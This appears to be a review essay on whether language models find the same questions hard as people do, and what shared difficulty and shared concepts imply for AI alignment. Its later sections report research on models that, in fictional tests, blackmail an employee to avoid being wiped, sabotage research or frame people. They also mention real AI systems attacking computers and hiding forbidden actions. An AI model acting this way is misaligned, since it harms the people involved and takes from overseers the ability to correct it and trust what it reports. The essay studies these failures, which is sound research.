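One of the hardest ARC questions for models is a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x7B all got it wrong, but they all got right an eighth-grade question about dams that was among the easiest for models.

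The match is weak partly because these human measures are a poor record of what people find hard. A school grade shows when pupils learn a topic rather than how many get a question wrong. Exam writers also include easy and hard questions in every grade, so grade and experts' difficulty ratings are almost uncorrelated in ARC. The MATH questions all come from the dataset's hardest level, which leaves less variation in difficulty to detect.

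Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, came closer to measuring learning difficulty by following three small models through fine-tuning instead of testing finished ones. The models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Sentence length, rare words, readability and similar properties together explained less than 10% of the variation in how well the models learned each example. Disagreement among the people who had labelled the examples was a better guide. But where people disagree, the official answer is partly arbitrary, so any learner would have trouble with it.

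### Difficulty for students

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used exams with difficulty scores from students in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* They gave the questions to 21 models and used the Rasch model to rank the questions by how hard the models found them. Separately, they showed each model the questions with the correct answers and asked how hard students would find them. The table shows how well each ranking matches the students' difficulty scores.

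| Exam | Questions | Models' own results | Models' predictions (average) | Hard for students, easy for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 32.2% |

The last column shows the share of questions in the hardest third for students that more than 90% of the models got right. By contrast, at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for students were ones that most of the models got wrong.

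The ranking of questions by difficulty for models is also unreliable, because the models answer so many correctly. About three quarters of the medical questions were solved by at least 90% of the 21 models. Each of these questions has 19, 20 or 21 correct answers, so most of the ranking consists of ties. A correlation of 0.13 may therefore mean that the exam was too easy for models, not that models and people find different questions hard.

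More capable models were not reliably better at predicting students' difficulties. Across the four exams, GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation, 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results, perhaps because the models learned from similar text. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

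Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging each model's predictions across several student roles improved them more, raising GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this improvement to random errors cancelling out, not to successful imitation of students.

They also conclude that models can't predict their own mistakes. On average, a model had rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the models had rated how hard the questions were for students. A teacher can rate a question as hard for the class without expecting to get it wrong, so these ratings are a poor test of whether models can predict their own mistakes.

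### Reading difficulty from a model's activity

Models are poor at predicting which questions students find difficult, but probes can estimate this quite accurately from the models' internal activity. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on the activity of 60 models just after they had processed a question. For competition maths problems, the best probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with difficulty scores based on human results. For GSM8K, where the scores were based on language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

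It seems odd that a model's activity contains more information about what people find hard than about what models find hard. The gap could have arisen because the two measures used different questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the same competition problems for both, comparing students' difficulty with each model's own success rate. The gap remained, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for students' difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

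Difficulty for students is easier to predict from a problem's wording than difficulty for models. A simple program that used only which words a problem contained scored 0.72 to 0.74 when predicting difficulty for students, but at most 0.47 for models. Perhaps certain words indicate advanced topics. The model-derived scores are also noisier. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, made only five attempts at each problem. If it has a 90% chance of solving a problem, it will succeed all five times in 59% of cases (0.9⁵), and the problem will look as easy as one it always solves. Noise can't fully explain the gap, because the gap was also large for Qwen models that made 50 attempts.

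When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but the correlation between the probes' predictions and the model's own difficulty fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The probes already predicted students' difficulty more accurately than the model's, and longer reasoning widened that gap. They still predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did.

The probes' success is compatible with the models' poor predictions in the exam study. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained each probe on hundreds of problems with known difficulty scores, so it could learn which parts of the model's activity were related to difficulty. Li and colleagues gave their models no such examples. The two studies also used different exams, and difficulty may be harder to predict for some exams than for others.

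A probe can't show whether the model uses the information, so researchers also change the activity along the direction the probe found. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed a small Qwen model's activity towards "easy", it solved more maths problems and wrote shorter answers. In their example, the unmodified model repeated one word until it reached the length limit, so the push may have helped by stopping such repetition.

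In a similar test in November 2026, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*) trained a probe to predict how long a model would reason about a problem. Pushing the model's activity along the probe's direction changed the probe's later readings but not the length of the reasoning. Surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation in the probe's readings. The researchers tried only one layer, direction and strength in one model, so a different intervention might have worked.

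Probes probably detect more than surface features. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe's readings were still related to difficulty after controlling for question length and topic.

### Reasoning models and human effort

The length of a model's reasoning can measure difficulty, much like a person's response time. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the larger GPT-OSS-120B used more tokens on sums with a carry than on sums without one when they were written in digits, but not clearly more when they were written in words. People's response times show the same pattern. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between reasoning length and human response times on tasks with made-up words.

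In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) found that how closely a model's difficulties match people's can depend on whether the model has been trained to reason. They used results from 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of short programs, and gave the same programs to seven small models. Each of the 20 programs came in five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with its steps rearranged into a confusing structure, and one with both meaningless names and the confusing structure.

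| Model | Trained to reason | Accuracy on original programs | Correlation with students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | Yes | 6% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Yes | 64% | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Yes | 45% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 5% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | No | 9% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 16% | 0.08 |
| CodeLlama-7B | No | 12% | 0.02 |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the model whose difficulty ranking was most like the students' was among the least accurate. But the least accurate models got so few questions right that their rankings depend on a few answers. The agreement may also arise simply because programs that take more steps to trace give both students and models that write out their reasoning more chances to make a mistake. A model that answers at once doesn't go through these steps.

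With misleading names, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 64% to 52%, while the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40% to 56%. The students' percentages appear to come from only a few dozen answers, so the rise could be due to chance.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Difficulty rankings also matter for training. Experts who can answer hard questions are scarce and expensive, so it would help if models could learn from easy questions and apply what they learned to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that they often can. They compared scores on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and without training:

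share of the gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

If a model scores 50% untrained, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy questions produced 8/10 = 80% as much improvement as the hard ones. In the experiments, mostly with Llama 2, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. It fell when the training questions were much easier than the test. For college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

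Kordi and colleagues found much less generalization. They divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty for models, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, whether the test questions were easier or harder, and some models did worse than before training.

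The two teams defined difficulty differently, which explains part of this conflict. Hase's team mostly used human measures, which on ARC correlated at most 0.14 with the team's model-based measure. A set of questions that are easy by school grade therefore includes many that are hard for models. Training on such a set exposes a model to questions that range from easy to hard for models, which Kordi's team deliberately prevented.

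The studies also measured success differently. Suppose a model scores 70% untrained and 71% after training on either easy or hard questions. Hase and colleagues would report that training on easy questions recovered 100% of the gap, while Kordi and colleagues would report a one-point gain. On ARC, Kordi's team found almost no gain from any group of questions.

Training methods matter too. Hase's team used at most ten examples in the prompt, or 160 for most other training, so their methods may mainly have led models to use what they already knew. Kordi's team changed all of a model's weights over five passes through the data, which could also damage existing abilities. Consistent with this, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems helped with hard ones under every method except ordinary fine-tuning. Harder examples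 also become more useful as the amount of training data grows, according to *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026).

Adding hard examples to training can even lower a model's accuracy. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve maths problems through reinforcement learning. It solved 29.0% of Level 4 problems after training on the first three of five difficulty levels, but 12.5% after training on all five.

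### Test questions in the training data

None of these large rankings controls for how often the models had already trained on the questions. ARC dates from 2018, and GSM8K and MATH from 2021, so later models' training text could easily include copies with answers. A question copied on many websites may be easy for a model however hard it is for students. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such prior training, which would weaken the match between model and human rankings even if models and people found the same unfamiliar questions hard.

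Exposure could also strengthen the match in the probe studies. Maths competitions usually put their hardest problems last. If a model has trained on a problem along with its competition number, its activity may encode the problem's difficulty without any analysis of the mathematics.

Using thousands of models doesn't solve the problem, because many models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. They share much of their training text and may share its gaps. A better test would give new questions, written after the models' training ended, to students and models at the same time. For models with public training text, researchers could instead correct for how often similar questions appear in it.

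## What difficulty says about concepts, and what that means for alignment

If students and models took the same new exam and found the same questions hard, we might naturally conclude that they understand the subject in a similar way, and perhaps that such models would be easy to align. This reasoning has four steps. Learners that find the same things hard may share an inductive bias. Learners with the same bias may form similar representations. If a model uses those representations to sort, infer and generalize as people do, it has human-like concepts. A model with human-like concepts may learn human values from little training and act on them.

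Each step in the inference from difficulty to concepts to alignment can fail. Students and reasoning models may find the same programs hard only because those programs take many steps to trace. Language models share some of people's trouble comparing numbers, but they also represent numbers as points on circles. The Qwen model that learned to count coloured blocks often didn't use its counts to answer a related question.

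### Same difficulties, different rules

Two hypothetical learners have to judge whether a story describes theft. One has learned that taking something without the owner's consent is theft, while the other has learned which words tend to appear in stories about theft. The table shows how many examples each might need to get 90% of the stories right.

| Stories to tell apart | Uses consent | Uses words |
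|---|---|---|
| She stole the bike / She bought the bike | 10 | 50 |
| She took the bike without asking / after asking | 20 | 400 |
| She drank her flatmate's milk, which he always minded / never minded | 60 | 3,000 |

The flatmate's consent is harder to spot because the story only hints at it, and the story also has few words typical of theft. The stories therefore get harder for both learners from top to bottom, and the rank correlation between their profiles is 1. If both then read "Her friend told her to steal the last slice of cake from his plate," the learner who uses consent says this isn't theft, while the one who uses words says it is. More stories of the original three kinds would never reveal this difference.

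The opposite can also happen. Imagine twins who learn to recognize multiples of 5 and multiples of 8 from the same labelled numbers by looking for patterns in the last digits. One reads the numbers in decimal and the other in binary. The decimal reader easily learns multiples of 5, which end in 0 or 5, but would have to learn 125 different three-digit endings to recognize multiples of 8. The binary reader easily learns multiples of 8, which end in 000 (40 is 101000), but no binary ending shows whether a number is a multiple of 5. The twins differ in which multiples they find easy, although they have the same inductive bias and the same data. Charton's networks are a real case of this, since they learned different divisors in different number bases.

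So whether people and models find the same things difficult is weak evidence about whether they share a concept. The evidence is stronger when researchers control for data and format, and when they include cases where the candidate rules give different answers.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A model can also pass a test that would show understanding in a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why using the example of the haiku, a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has 8 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, an examiner can rule them all out with a few well-chosen questions. The paper calls such a set a keystone.

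Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, which labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone if

any f in F that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself

and no smaller set would do. The guarantee covers only the interpretations in F. A model with an interpretation outside F could answer everything in S correctly and still be wrong about other examples. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one of their cases, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when it had to complete a poem, and then recognized that its words didn't rhyme.

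"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. They were wrong about 27.5% of the time when asked whether something was an example. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it scales the rate so that guessing scores 1.

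The study gave none of these tasks to people, which is an important gap. The researchers judged that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make the models' mistakes. But plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one. Many people would also hesitate over another of the study's examples, in which Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer.

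A second test is less open to this objection. The researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, did so about 1.5% of the time. All these models are at least a year and a half old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The logical point still holds for exams, including those that rank questions by difficulty. A good score means the same for a model as for a person only if the model's possible misunderstandings are like a person's.

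### Asking which things are alike

Researchers can study representations more directly by asking people and models which things are similar. In the odd-one-out task, a participant picks which of three objects fits least well with the other two. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects. The choices came from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a Google model that takes images as well as text.

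There are more than a billion ways to pick three objects out of 1,854, so even millions of choices cover less than half a percent of them. Du and colleagues filled in the rest with a method that gives each object a score of zero or more on a set of dimensions, 66 in this case. The similarity s of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of the product of their scores. The probability that object k is the odd one out among i, j and k is then

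exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "fine pattern", with invented scores of (2, 1) for a zebra, (2, 0) for a horse and (0, 2) for a chessboard. The similarity is 2×2 + 1×0 = 4 for zebra and horse, 2 for zebra and chessboard, and 0 for horse and chessboard. The formula gives an 87% chance that a participant picks the chessboard as the odd one out, 12% for the horse and less than 2% for the zebra. A computer program starts with the participants' choices and finds the scores that best predict them.

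The dimensions derived from the models' choices were easy to interpret, and the resulting similarities closely resembled those from people's choices. They also resembled activity in parts of the human brain that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places.

Several findings limit what this shows. People often disagree about the odd one out. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that, because of this disagreement, predictions of people's choices can be at most about 68% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. Predictions from Llama 3 70B's representations were less accurate than that maximum. However, the people had seen pictures, while the model had only text.

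A model's answers may also depend on how researchers ask. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared several ways of measuring which things GPT-3 treated as similar. The similarities from its odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in those from people's choices. But the similarities from a language model's answers to another kind of question accounted for less than half of the variation in those from GPT-3's odd-one-out choices. If a concept is something a learner can use for many purposes, this inconsistency is evidence against human-like concepts in GPT-3, despite its close match with people on one task. The same may not hold for models several generations newer.

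Representing concepts as points in a space may also misrepresent how people think about them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that human judgements of similarity break the rules of distance. For example, people may find North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea, but the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

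The same work reports that GPT-4's similarity judgements for colours and consonants reproduce patterns found in people, although the model has never seen a colour or heard a sound. Text written by people who see and hear evidently contains enough information to reconstruct these patterns. Language models learn from such text, so when they agree with people, the two sets of judgements aren't independent.

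Researchers can also make a model's representations more human-like and see what else changes. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) notes that people organize objects at several levels, from breeds of dog to broad categories such as animals and tools, and that vision models capture some of these levels poorly. The researchers trained a teacher model to imitate people's similarity judgements, then trained existing vision models to match the structure of the teacher's representations. The adjusted models predicted people's judgements better, including on a new set of questions at different levels. They also generalized better on other tasks, including some with images unlike those in their training data. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the representations themselves, though part of the benefit could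 come from other information the models picked up from the teacher.

### Natural abstractions

Similar representations in very different learners would be less surprising if the world itself favoured certain concepts. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost everything about its effect on them from its temperature, pressure and a few other quantities. If X is the full state of the gas and Y is something far away, a summary f(X) loses nothing relevant when

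P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

The hypothesis is that most of the world can be summarised briefly in this way, that people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries, and that a wide range of other learners will find the same ones. Children's word learning gives it some support, because a child can often learn "dog" from a handful of examples. Those are far too few to rule out every other way of grouping animals and objects, so the child must already favour a grouping close to the one adults use. The shared preference for simple rules in sorting tasks also fits the hypothesis. The similar number codes found in many language models fit it too, although those models learned from similar text.

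In *Alignment by Default* (2020), Wentworth applied the idea to human values. Suppose a model learning to predict the world forms a concept of what people value because this helps it predict what they do. Developers could then align it with a modest amount of further training on imperfect examples, such as people's ratings of its behaviour. The examples would only have to fit that concept better than the model's other concepts, not define human values, just as pointing at a dog is enough to teach a child the word. Wentworth put the chance of this happening without any special effort at only about 10%.

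Human values may not be a natural abstraction. A system could predict people well using many separate concepts, such as politeness, guilt, law and reputation, without combining them into one. People also disagree much more about values than about what counts as a dog. Language models' moral ratings track people's average ratings quite closely, but models often give different reasons for the same verdict, so the match doesn't show that they use one shared concept.

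The examples may also fit a neighbouring concept better than the intended one. If raters sometimes approve of a flattering lie, "what a rater would approve of" fits their ratings perfectly, while "what is good for people" fits them with a few errors. More ratings from the same raters would strengthen the evidence for the wrong concept.

### Learning values from similarities

Human-like representations might help a model learn values even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a household robot that steals some candy and gets a mild reprimand. Its owner would want it to also avoid similar acts without trying each one, but which acts it avoids depends on which ones it represents as similar.

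Their mathematical model predicts the value of a new action from the ratings of known ones:

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y contains the known ratings, K the similarities among the known actions, and K* the similarities between known and new actions. If the known actions have zero similarity to one another, the prediction is the sum of their ratings, each weighted by its similarity to the new action. Suppose stealing candy has a rating of −30 and returning a lost purse has +40. One learner might judge that shoplifting a pen has a similarity of 0.9 to stealing candy and 0.1 to returning the purse. It would predict 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × 40 = −23, and so would avoid shoplifting. A learner that pays more attention to the kind of object might use 0.4 and 0.6. It would predict +12, and so would not avoid shoplifting, even though it knows the same two ratings.

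For the main experiment, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions based on ETHICS, the benchmark of moral questions. People rated the actions and judged how similar they were to each other. The researchers then obtained similarities from 20 language models, including GPT-4o, and measured how well each model's similarities correlated with people's. A simple learning program used one model's similarities at a time. It made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, receiving the human rating after each, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

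Programs that used more human-like similarities chose better-rated actions in both phases and took fewer immoral ones while learning. The researchers repeated the experiment with ratings for ten qualities, including honesty and fairness, and got broadly similar results except for how difficult an action would be. Human-like similarities gave no significant advantage in predicting the difficulty of new actions, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult. In a control experiment where the program had to learn the number of characters in each description, human-like similarities were not the best guide.

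This is the most direct evidence for the last step of the argument, but it is limited. The learning program had no goals beyond the ratings, so the experiment couldn't test whether a system that knows people's values would act on them. The 1,000 choices average 40 per action, so the program needed few different actions but a lot of feedback. Models with more human-like similarities may also understand the descriptions better. In a separate simulation, Wynn and colleagues deliberately damaged the similarities and performance fell, but a drop was almost inevitable because they had calculated the undamaged similarities from the moral scores the program had to learn.

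### Unfamiliar cases and strong optimization

A model that agrees with people about ordinary actions may disagree with them about strange ones. This matters more when a system searches for the action the model rates highest. Suppose the model misjudges one action in a thousand. Someone who picks at random from the actions it approves will rarely get a bad one. But if a system searches a million actions, the model will misjudge about a thousand of them. If it badly overrates just one, the search is likely to pick that one.

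Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that lead to good behaviour in training and to disaster in a much more powerful system. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes the worry seriously but replies that developers need an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to act against people's control, not one whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. Its reasons could be quite unlike a person's, as long as it rejects those opportunities in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Image classifiers, for instance, make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

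If Carlsmith is right, human-like concepts are less necessary for safety than the argument from difficulty suggests. They would still be useful, because a system with alien concepts is harder to predict in new situations. Carlsmith also considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain an AI smarter than people.

Good behaviour in current models doesn't settle the matter either way. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned. Hubinger would find it a close call to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a typical person would want. But the essay also explains why Hubinger remains very worried about future models.

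### Knowing values without acting on them

The sharpest dispute is about the difference between understanding values and having them. In 2007, Yudkowsky described a machine that grants wishes literally. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, which throws her clear. The story illustrates how much people leave unstated when they make a wish. GPT-4 could easily have explained that this wasn't what the person meant.

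In October 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that such abilities should persuade people that one important part of the alignment problem is much closer to a solution than Yudkowsky, Soares and others had predicted. On his reading, they had expected it to be very hard to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. GPT-4 came close to being such a function, and it was available for people to use rather than hidden inside a superintelligence that might not cooperate.

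Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to understand what people want, and that their main concern was the harder problem of making it care. Their colleague Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* had made the same point. Barnett had not claimed that GPT-4 cared about anything, so the two sides partly disagreed about what the earlier writings had meant. The example of the million plans is also relevant to Barnett's argument, because a function that judges ordinary outcomes as well as a person does may still fail when a powerful system searches for outcomes the function rates highly.

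Later experiments at Anthropic showed that a model can apply a concept correctly and still not act on it. In a fictional scenario, a model that handles a company's email finds out that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from models that chose blackmail. One wrote that using personal information as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead on the grounds that its goal was too important.

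In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. The effect of its safety training seems to have depended partly on whether it was playing Claude.

### How far alignment training carries over

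If training can point a model to a concept it already has, a small amount of training should change its behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues tested this, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios that tempted it to. The table shows the average rate of these behaviours after different kinds of fine-tuning.

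| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None of the sets below | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of them | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right behaviour had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as 28 times as much training on lookalike scenarios, even though the AI did not face the dilemma itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on lookalike scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed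 anyone in the test but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from it.

This is roughly what we would expect if the advice taught the model a general concept, while the lookalike scenarios mainly taught it to recognize a type of test. But the advice worked well only after Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no such training. So the model may have learned a style of careful reasoning rather than a concept of right and wrong.

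Another set of experiments trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without adopting it. Models that remembered it better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than the words. Even so, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. So did Claude Opus 4.5, a later and much better-behaved model.

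Other work from 2026 also found that the effects of training can extend to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that models generalize better from alignment training if they first learn the content of the document that describes their intended behaviour.

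At the end of the year, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

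These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious kind of training generalized badly, and they had to try many datasets to find some that did better. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks can measure, whereas Lindsey is also concerned with failures nobody has tested for. The evidence counts against the strongest form of alignment by default, in which almost any reasonable examples would point a model to human values, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form in which the right examples can.

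None of these studies connects the result to human-like representations. Researchers could test the connection directly by taking models that differ in how closely their similarity judgements match people's, giving each the same advice on ethical dilemmas, and measuring how much training each needs before it behaves well in new situations. If the models with more human-like judgements needed less training, the last step of the argument would have support from systems that act, as well as from a program choosing among 25 descriptions.

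Such a test would have to examine what happens inside the models as well as what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An earlier model that recognized blackmail and decided to go ahead might have written this down, as Claude did in the story about Kyle, but a newer one could reach the same decision without mentioning it in its text.
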